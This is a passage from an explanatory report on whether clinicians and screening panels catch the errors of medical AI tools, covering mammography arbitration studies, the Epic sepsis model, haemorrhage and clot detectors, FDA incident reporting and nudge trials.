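If an algorithm scores a cancer low, a person has to notice it unprompted. When the algorithm flags a cancer that a reader passed as normal, someone has to decide which assessment to accept, and under double reading that decision goes to arbitration.

An arbitration panel can recall a healthy woman on a false suspicion, or send home a woman whose cancer one of the readings had correctly flagged. It can't catch a cancer that both readings missed, because it never sees that mammogram. Arbitration can therefore lower sensitivity but not raise it, compared with recalling every woman whom either reading flagged. Programmes accept this loss because arbitration spares many healthy women a recall.

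### Before and after arbitration

The simulation from Victoria had to assume how a third reader would treat an algorithm's opinion. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with real third readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They sampled 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602 of them. Most of those excluded had images the algorithm could not process. The human arm used the original decisions of the first and second readers. In the AI arm, a Google algorithm replaced the second reader.

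Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the 8,732 cases that the centres' own rules would have sent to arbitration. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case in which either reader wants a recall. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before seeing the readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion and boxes marking the areas the algorithm had flagged as suspicious, but no scores. The mammograms were several years old, so the outcome did not affect any woman's care.

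Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The programme found 352 at the original screening and 235 at the next round, three years later. Another 136 were interval cancers, diagnosed between the two rounds.

| Result | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
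| Interval cancers flagged | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the AI arm, arbitration cut the number of healthy women facing recall from about 5,300 to about 1,440. It also removed nearly all of the algorithm's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 cancers and the human arm 403. Afterwards the totals were 356 and 347, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

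Simulations can badly overstate an algorithm's benefit if they misrepresent how disagreements are resolved. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the same Google system raised cancer detection by 17.7% when researchers simulated it as the second reader, but by less than 3% with real panels.

Arbitration also missed cancers when no algorithm was involved. The programme had originally recalled all 352 women in the first row and so found their cancers, but the new pairs in the human arm dismissed 26 of these women. The new pairs had slightly less information than the original panels, because some of the copied notes did not show where the first readers had seen something suspicious. Even so, one panel can evidently dismiss a cancer that another recalls.

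### The 93 dismissed cancers

The panels overruled the algorithm on 93 women it had flagged who did have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the algorithm in these cases. That is true in hindsight, but it is weak evidence that the panels judged badly.

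One way to tell is to compare how often readers overruled the algorithm on different groups of women. The number of cancers the algorithm flagged in each group can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Women flagged by the algorithm | Number | Overruled by the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer diagnosed later | about 105 | 80 (about 76%) |

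The panels rarely dismissed cancers that the programme had originally found. But they dismissed cancers diagnosed later about as often as they dismissed healthy women, so their judgement added almost nothing for this group. This counts less heavily against the panels because the original readers or panels had cleared all of these women, and some of the cancers may have been invisible or not yet present.

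The algorithm often flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong area. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the algorithm did not mark the cancer at all. It marked only the cancer in 24 and the cancer along with other areas in 20. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, of which it marked one. A pair of readers who dismissed a marked area of healthy tissue were therefore right about that area, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere.

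Other algorithms also often mark the wrong location. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an algorithm marked the site of the cancer in 16 of 46 interval cancers and somewhere else in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, describes ten interval cancers on examinations with a raised score. The tool had marked the cancer in three and another part of the breast in seven. Claims that an algorithm "detects" a quarter of interval cancers therefore need checking against the location of its marks. The Google system flagged 27% of interval cancers, but only 16% with a mark in the right place.

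That leaves 48 women whom the panels sent home although the algorithm had marked a real cancer. Earlier mammograms may explain some of these decisions. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram for comparison, against half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A density that has not changed in three years is reassuring, although some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged. Only the panels could make this comparison, because the algorithm does not analyse earlier images.

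False marks may also have made readers trust the algorithm less. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. After the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits.

Xi and Golden call for work on building experts' trust, but more trust alone would have led to many unnecessary recalls. Had the panels accepted every one of the algorithm's flags, they would have recalled 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more without. That is about 25 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer, or about 48 if only cancers that the algorithm had marked at least partly correctly are counted. The AI arm's actual rate was four. The panels lacked a way to tell the few good flags from the many bad ones, and boxes without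 scores gave them little help.

### What arbitration does to the workload saving

Replacing the second reader with the algorithm halves the number of ordinary readings, but the algorithm disagreed with the first reader more often than a human second reader did. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other, where every proposed recall already went to a panel.

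Warren and colleagues estimated that reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Their published counts give a smaller saving under that assumption:

1 − (45,602 + 5 × 5,283) / (91,204 + 5 × 3,449) ≈ 34%.

The reduction is also about a third at each centre separately. It falls to roughly 31% if the calculation includes the 8.7% of women whose images the algorithm could not process, since they would still need two readers. This is a large reduction, but it moves work from routine reading to panels, and many services have fewer people qualified to sit on panels than to do routine reading.

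The panels' job also becomes more monotonous. About 93% of the cases they arbitrated across both arms were healthy women.

### Reviewing cases that only the algorithm flagged

A programme can instead keep both human readers and use the algorithm as an extra check. The Scottish GEMINI evaluation did this in Grampian, where the service paused changes to its X-ray machines to avoid repeating the earlier upgrade problem. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,889 women.

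Two people read every mammogram, and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the algorithm's output. If they decided against recall but the algorithm had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the algorithm's marks visible. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

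The senior readers overruled the algorithm 96% of the time, usually quickly. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of the cases, though three of the 11 cancers were among them. In more than half of the dismissals, they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign.

The readers seem to have held the algorithm's flags to about the usual standard rather than dismissing them wholesale. One in five of the women they recalled had cancer, close to the 21.9% in the centre's routine screening. They were also told to recall women with subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones, which may have made them more receptive than Warren's panels.

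Nobody yet knows how many cancers the GEMINI reviewers dismissed, because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not complete. The study's data so far show only the correct flags that the reviewers accepted. Warren and colleagues could count both accepted and rejected correct flags because they used old mammograms.

The size of the panel again affects the saving. De Vries and colleagues simulated a version in which the algorithm also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a mammogram was normal. Human readings would fall by 31% if one person handled each extra review, 25% with two people and 19% with three.

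A German screening unit made the algorithm an independent third reader for 15,356 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this raised the number of cases going to consensus from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. The extra 149 recalls found ten cancers, so about 14 healthy women were recalled for each cancer found, compared with four in GEMINI. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a hormone-sensitive, slowly dividing type with a relatively good outlook.

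The German panels could see the algorithm's results, but they still overruled it and recalled 13 women whose cancers it had missed. Four of these cancers were triple-negative, an aggressive type. In all 13 cases, a human reader had already flagged the case.

In both studies, panels were far less likely to recall a woman flagged only by the algorithm than one flagged by a reader. The German panels recalled about half of the women flagged by a human reader, but only 17% of those flagged by the algorithm alone. This could simply be because the human flags were better, since in many of those cases two readers had suspected cancer, and in some the cancer was obvious.

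The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial allows a fairer comparison. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, panels there recalled 14.2% of examinations flagged by radiologists and a smaller share of those flagged by the algorithm. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that women recalled because of the algorithm were more likely to have cancer than those recalled because of a single radiologist. If panels had applied the same standard to both groups, their cancer rates would probably have been more similar. This is the best sign so far that panels require more evidence to act on a flag from software than on one from a colleague, though a few very obvious cancers among the algorithm's flags could produce the same pattern.

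### Panels overrule correct human readers too

Four of GEMINI's 11 extra cancers had already been through arbitration before the algorithm flagged them. A human reader had presumably suspected something in each case, and an arbiter had decided against recall.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) used Norwegian records from before the use of AI to follow 487,118 women for two years after screening. Of the 911 interval cancers, 117 (12.8%) were in women whose mammograms a panel had discussed and dismissed. The same was true of 277 of the 2,016 cancers found at the next round (13.7%).

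These panels were still right far more often than wrong. When only one of the two readers was suspicious, the panels recalled 8,810 women and found 697 cancers. They dismissed another 27,008, of whom 340, or 1.3%, had a cancer diagnosis within two years. In a small English audit by Williams, Deane and colleagues, in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* (2021), 11 of the 829 women whom arbiters had returned to routine screening, also 1.3%, had a cancer in the same breast at the next round.

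Not all of these dismissals were necessarily mistakes, because the later cancer may not have been the finding that worried the reader. If the dismissed Norwegian women had developed interval cancers at the same rate as women whom both readers had passed, they would have had about 51 instead of 117. The excess of 66 is a rough estimate of how many cancers the panels could have caught, but it may be too high because some of these women probably had a higher risk of cancer to begin with.

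Panels in Norway still dismiss most of the examinations they discuss. In 2024, they discussed 7.2% of all examinations, and 3.2% of all examinations led to a recall, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

Panels dismissed most suspicions even without the algorithm. In Warren's human arm, readers had flagged 51 of the cancers that were diagnosed later, and the panels dismissed 30 of them (59%). In the AI arm, they dismissed 75%. The algorithm's misplaced marks could account for much of that difference.

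### The same profession, too trusting and too sceptical

Experienced British readers have shown both automation bias and algorithm aversion on mammograms. They missed cancers that one tool had left unmarked and dismissed cancers that a different tool had marked. Rejecting a correct output is algorithm aversion by definition, whatever the motive. A general tendency to trust software too much can't explain both errors.

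A reluctance to recall women could explain why both groups made the same final decision, to send the woman home. The eye-tracked readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly marked. Experienced readers may be more reassured by a missing mark than alarmed by one that is present. This would not apply to all readers, since inexperienced radiologists followed suggested categories that were too high and also followed false marks on brain scans.

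How often the algorithm is right when it contradicts a reader probably matters more. Most of the simulated suggestions in the 2023 experiment were correct, so it made sense for readers to follow them. GEMINI's reviewers had reason to dismiss the cases that the algorithm brought back, because they found a cancer in fewer than one in 100 of them. PRAIM's safety net falls between the two, with about one in 11 alerts leading to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists accepted nearly half of its alerts.

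Arbiters are also better equipped to question a wrong output. They work in pairs, can see a colleague's opinion and often have earlier mammograms. Warren's readers had an average of 13.5 years' experience, and their training included 100 cases showing both the algorithm's decision and the correct answer. They also looked at the images before seeing the algorithm's marks. This may not have helped much, because judging the images first gave the Milan radiologists little protection, but those radiologists were working alone.

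The reader's role may also matter, because an arbiter's task is to weed out false suspicions, while a first reader's is to find cancer. Unblinded second readers in Cooper and colleagues' study seemed to go along with a colleague's suspicions, although arbiters routinely reject them.

These results don't show that panels would have accepted the same boxes from a person, because Warren's readers always knew which opinion came from software. A label-swapping experiment like the one with chest X-rays would be needed to separate distrust of algorithms from ordinary caution about recalls.

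## Whether errors are caught in ordinary hospital practice

Many breast screening programmes pay for two readings, so disagreements can go to a panel. In most hospital diagnoses, a single doctor interprets the scan or assesses the patient and is normally the only check on an algorithm's errors. Researchers have rarely measured how well this check works. Of about 20 studies and reviews discussed below, only one, from Moscow, clearly counts what radiologists reported in routine work when they could see the output of an algorithm that had missed something. Most of the others measure the products' accuracy or how often doctors make mistakes.

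### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. One of its products calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the product's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

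Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them received antibiotics in time anyway. Clinicians had not treated the other 183 promptly. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of those 183.

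Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Those 183 patients matter, but a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Epic also called the configuration hypothetical. This limits what the study can show about human checking, because it measured what the model would have flagged, not how staff responded to alerts.

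The model's design helps explain the poor result. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data collected before patients had received tests or treatment.

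The algorithm was in effect copying the clinician, which is the reverse of automation bias. A rising score would seem to confirm the judgment of a doctor who already suspected sepsis, but a doctor who had overlooked it would get little warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version in two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median lead time of zero minutes.

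Staff may have learned to ignore the model's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023. Ignoring alerts is reasonable when most are false, but it means staff also miss the few that are correct.

### What changed in the second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses a different statistical method and can be adjusted by each hospital using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. It also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before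 a doctor had ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
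| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score in that situation. The model also misses 40% of the remaining cases at these thresholds, so it gives no useful warning for 46% to 58% of all patients with sepsis, and doctors and nurses have to recognise those patients without its help.

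The study can't show how often staff caught the sepsis cases that the model missed. It counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had eventually taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the staff both missed a case and the patient was never treated, the study would have counted that patient as free of sepsis.

Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

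### Brain haemorrhages and lung clots

Emergency departments use algorithms to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans, often so that radiologists can read urgent scans first. The Moscow study *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) followed three commercial tools at 67 hospitals. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 3,409 scans, 1,101 of which showed a haemorrhage. The hospitals' radiologists could see the tools' results when they wrote their reports.

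Two other studies allow a similar comparison. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* covers patients with head injuries, and *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* covers blood clots in the lungs at three centres.

| Condition | Missed by the tool | Of these, found by radiologists | Falsely flagged by the tool | Of these, cleared by radiologists |
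|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage, Moscow | 45 | 45 | 293 | At least 289 |
| Brain haemorrhage after injury | 11 | 11 | 46 | 46 |
| Lung clots | 7 | At least 5 | 36 | At least 31 |

These results look far better than those of the NHS readers, who typically found only 39% of the cancers that a mammography tool had left unmarked. Part of the difference is probably real, since most bleeds are easier to see than a faint cancer. The Moscow radiologists missed only 12 of the 1,101 haemorrhages, or 1.1%. At that rate, they would miss about half a case on average in every 45, so catching all 45 that the tools missed is unremarkable unless those cases were especially difficult. The missed cases in the head-injury study may have been difficult, because ten of the 11 were in the mildest category.

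The Moscow result is weak evidence about automation bias, though, because using the tools was optional. Radiologists who never opened the output could not have been biased by it.

The way researchers establish the right answer can also inflate a catch rate. Suppose that readers truly catch a share c of the algorithm's misses, and that the experts who supply the correct answers notice a share f of the cases that both the readers and the algorithm missed. The catch rate will then appear to be

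c / (c + (1 − c) × f).

If readers catch 70% of the haemorrhages the tool misses, and the experts notice only a fifth of those that both the tool and the reader missed, the apparent catch rate is 92%. If the experts notice none of them, it is 100%, even if the readers missed most of the tool's errors. The Moscow experts could see both the radiologist's report and the tool's result, and two matching negatives may well have reassured them. They found no haemorrhage that both the radiologist and the tool had missed, but there could have been some that they overlooked too.

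A study that takes the radiologist's own report as the correct answer has an even bigger problem, because the radiologist then catches every algorithm error by definition.

### How radiologists treat the flags

Radiologists seem to dismiss false flags easily. Most of the 101 false flags examined in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* were caused by things radiologists see every day. The software mistook thickened membranes for blood in 35 cases, and most of the rest were dense tumours, image artefacts, calcium deposits or blood vessels. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a tool's output differed in some way from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations, and a specialist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two.

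Radiologists can also dismiss correct flags. A tool had flagged each of the 12 haemorrhages that the Moscow radiologists missed, so they either did not look at the flag or rejected it.

A survey suggests why radiologists might pay little attention to true flags. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, asked 65 radiologists about a tool they used when reading scans remotely. Only 12 thought false alerts were acceptably rare, and only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their own impression. Twenty-one felt legally vulnerable when overriding it.

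Only four of the 65 respondents said they looked less carefully at a scan the tool had marked as negative. This is mildly reassuring, but people may not notice when they are being less careful. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, radiologists' stated doubts about advice labelled as AI did not stop them from following it.

Results for whole departments are mixed. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a prospective study of nearly 10,000 head scans, in which radiologists detected haemorrhage less accurately with a triage tool than without it. The researchers concluded only that the tool had not improved performance. The overall figures can't show whether the extra mistakes were on scans that the tool also got wrong, as we would expect if automation bias caused them.

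A tool for detecting lung clots did better in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, a study of clots that turn up on scans done for other reasons. Radiologists reported these clots in 0.35% of scans before a hospital introduced the software and in 0.63% a year later. But the software found only 65.6% of the clots in the scans it analysed, and it failed to analyse 21.3% of eligible scans. A radiologist who takes an unmarked scan as a negative result could be looking at one the software never processed.

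### Fractures in the emergency department

Resident doctors and nurse practitioners, rather than radiologists, often make the initial assessment of emergency X-rays, according to *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a British trial of fracture software. The protocol cites estimates that 3.7% to 8.7% of these X-rays end in a missed fracture. English hospitals take about 2.1 million of them a year, which would mean roughly 78,000 to 183,000 missed fractures.

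A radiologist's report may correct an algorithm's mistake, but not immediately. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an algorithm took a median of 10.6 seconds to process a chest X-ray, compared with 3.3 hours for the radiologist's report. Until the report arrived, emergency doctors at a hospital using the algorithm would have only its output and their own judgement. The algorithm missed about a quarter of the rib fractures. Doctors didn't see its output during the study, so the study didn't test whether emergency doctors would have caught those errors. But in the experiments with mammograms and brain scans, inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions.

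### Second readings outside breast screening

Hospitals sometimes arrange a second reading, and radiologists have argued for decades about whether it is worthwhile. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, reviewed 46 studies, excluding screening and the checking of trainees' work. The rate of significant disagreement between readings ranged from 0.4% to 22%, depending mostly on which patients and readers the researchers chose.

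| Examinations | Second reader | Significant disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,081 emergency head CTs | Specialist in brain imaging | 0.4% |
| 1,000 brain and spine cases | Colleague in the same specialty | 2% |
| 11,222 CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations | Group of colleagues | 2.7% |
| 143 CTs of cancer patients | Radiologist at another hospital | 17% |
| 773 children's examinations | Specialist in children's imaging | 22% |

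Most of the disagreements did not change the patient's care. The disagreements behind the 17% figure in the table changed treatment in 3% of cases. In a study of abdominal scans after injuries, readers disagreed about 30% of the scans, but the second reading changed care in only 2.3%.

The highest rates may also overstate how often first readers err. Specialist hospitals tend to receive difficult cases, and in many of these studies the researchers treated the specialist's opinion as correct, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's error.

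Geijer and Geijer concluded that disagreement was generally low and that hospitals might do better to reserve double reading for high-risk examinations. They cite a Norwegian survey in which radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations and spent an estimated 20% to 25% of their working hours doing so.

A low disagreement rate is ambiguous, because a second reader who changes 2% of reports may be finding nearly all the errors or only half of them. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* gives a better idea of what two readers miss. Among 3,902 emergency head scans with 176 confirmed haemorrhages, the algorithms flagged 24 that the first reader had missed. The second reader found 16 of these and missed eight. The first reader missed about one haemorrhage in seven. If the second reader had missed the same share at random, both would have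 missed only three or four of the 24. So these readers tended to miss the same cases, as readers do in breast screening. The true number of double misses may be higher, because nobody reviewed the 3,517 scans that both readers and all three algorithms had called negative.

Software can also do the second reading after a radiologist has finished the report. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an algorithm disagreed with the reports on 5,289 of 25,104 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed them all in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. The yield per disagreement was small, but the review took far less time than a quarter of a department's working hours. At that speed, the radiologist may have missed other findings.

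Similar checks have found omissions elsewhere. At one NHS trust, *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* reported rates of missed findings from 0.02% for rib fractures to 0.92% for emphysema, presumably as a share of the examinations checked. For the conditions with confirmed findings, between 54% and 94% of the software's flags were wrong. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, the original readings of heart scans had missed ten of 22 lung clots that software flagged.

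The algorithm can't bias the first reading because the radiologist has already finished it. But, like arbitration, this arrangement can't reveal a finding that both the radiologist and the algorithm missed.

### What incident reports can show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, including diagnostic software. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must also report these deaths and injuries, but individual clinicians can choose whether to report.

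Very few reports concern algorithms. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reported events, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All involved 36 of the 691 devices examined. The other 655 had no reported events but may still have made mistakes.

Suppose a woman hits her head and has a small haemorrhage, but the software marks her scan negative. If the radiologist sees the bleed anyway, the radiology report is correct, she gets treatment, and nobody has an obvious reason to tell the FDA. If the radiologist misses it too, she goes home and may recover without anyone looking at the scan again. If she comes back worse, her doctors may assume the bleeding is new. For the software error to be reported, someone must go back to the first scan, see the haemorrhage, find out that the software had marked the scan negative,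 and decide that the device was at fault, not just the radiologist.

Omissions that clinicians catch therefore rarely appear in the database, because no harm follows, and neither do those they miss, because nobody notices them. At the rate in the Moscow sample, the three tools there would have missed about 5,800 haemorrhages in the 439,542 scans they processed. That is about 12 times the number of errors that had been reported to the FDA for all 691 devices.

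The reports that do exist are hard to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that they often don't establish whether the device caused the event, and that the only standard indication of severity is the type of event. One blood glucose monitor accounted for 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, but many of those came from users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A device may also have many reports only because its users are attentive.

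Recalls have a similar weakness as evidence about human checking. A manufacturer may discover a fault in its own tests and withdraw or correct the product. The recall then shows that the fault existed, but not whether any clinician had noticed it.

### Normal chest X-rays with no radiologist

Some developers want an algorithm to sort chest X-rays, report the clearly normal ones without a radiologist and leave the rest for people to read. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite research in which such sorting was fully correct for 99.95% of X-rays, with clinically significant discrepancies in the other 0.05%.

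Radiologists appear to do worse. The 47 relevant omissions in 25,104 chest X-rays are a rate of 0.19%, nearly four times as high. But those radiologists read every X-ray, including the difficult ones that an autonomous system would pass to a person. The two studies may also have used different standards for what counts as significant, and the 47 exclude anything the algorithm also missed.

The number of misses also doesn't measure how serious they are. A radiologist who overlooks five small scars has the same error rate as an algorithm that overlooks five collapsed lungs. This is a realistic concern for chest X-rays, because the network that had learned to recognise chest drains did worst on patients with untreated collapsed lungs. In a fair comparison, the radiologist and the algorithm would read the same X-rays, and experts would grade how serious each miss was without knowing which were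 the algorithm's.

An emergency doctor often looks at an X-ray before any report arrives, and might notice a large collapse even if the official report said "normal". But that doctor usually has less training in reading X-rays than a radiologist, and the algorithm's report would give them a reason to doubt what they saw.

A hospital would also struggle to confirm that the error rate was staying low. If one automatic report in 2,000 contains a significant error, a radiologist who rechecks 1,000 of them at random has about a 61% chance of finding no errors. The hospital would need to recheck about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the radiologist never missed an error.

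## Measures meant to make human checking work

A hospital can try to make an algorithm's errors easier to catch by changing when clinicians see the output, what appears beside it, or how the algorithm behaves. Researchers have tested the first two on clinicians, mostly in small experiments. Changing the algorithm has a clearer effect on its outputs, but there is little evidence of how this affects the people who check those outputs.

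### An unaided judgement first

The simplest measure is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the algorithm's. They take longer and search without prompts, but they have their own opinion to compare with the output.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians each diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs, with suggestions from an algorithm that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians answered before seeing each suggestion and again afterward. The others saw the suggestion from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

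Final accuracy was about the same with both orders. For physicians, the difference was two percentage points, with a plausible range from nine points in one direction to five in the other, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians answer before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, because more participants deferred to the algorithm when it went first. They called a participant deferential if that person never gave a correct answer when the algorithm was wrong. When the suggestion came with a written explanation from a language model, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher if the algorithm went first.

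This measure counts lack of knowledge as deference. Unaided, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions on average. At that accuracy, a physician who ignored the algorithm would still get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and so count as deferential. The 19-point difference also amounts to only about four people, because the experiment split the physicians into eight groups of about 19.

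The radiologists in Milan likewise followed wrong suggestions almost as often when they had judged the mammogram first. Judging first may also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians received them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

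An unaided judgement may be more valuable if the hospital acts on it. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion whenever the algorithm substantially changes a clinician's assessment. In the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, a language model's advice made 23 correct answers wrong and corrected about 110. A second person would have had to review at least 133 answers, or 18%, to see all 23. As with blinded second reading, this works only if the second person forms an independent opinion.

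### A traffic light beside the advice

A nudge changes how people see a choice without taking any options away. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use language models. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

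The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's general accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

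Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may recover much of the loss. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the nudge trial had no group that received only correct advice.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show whether the nudge also made physicians reject correct advice. This matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than in ordinary use. Suppose the nudge raised scores by 17.2 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by two on the others. The average gain would be 7.6 points, as in the trial. The nudge would then improve scores overall only if more than about 10% of recommendations were wrong:

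2 / (2 + 17.2) ≈ 10%.

The lights may also have looked more reliable than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors, and the three models might never have made those mistakes themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may well rate the answer highly, and the other two models may be wrong in the same way. The light would then be orange or green when it should be red.

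The trial tested the accuracy figure and the coloured lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. Displaying the figure takes almost no computation, whereas the lights require three more model queries for every recommendation.

### Explanations as a safeguard

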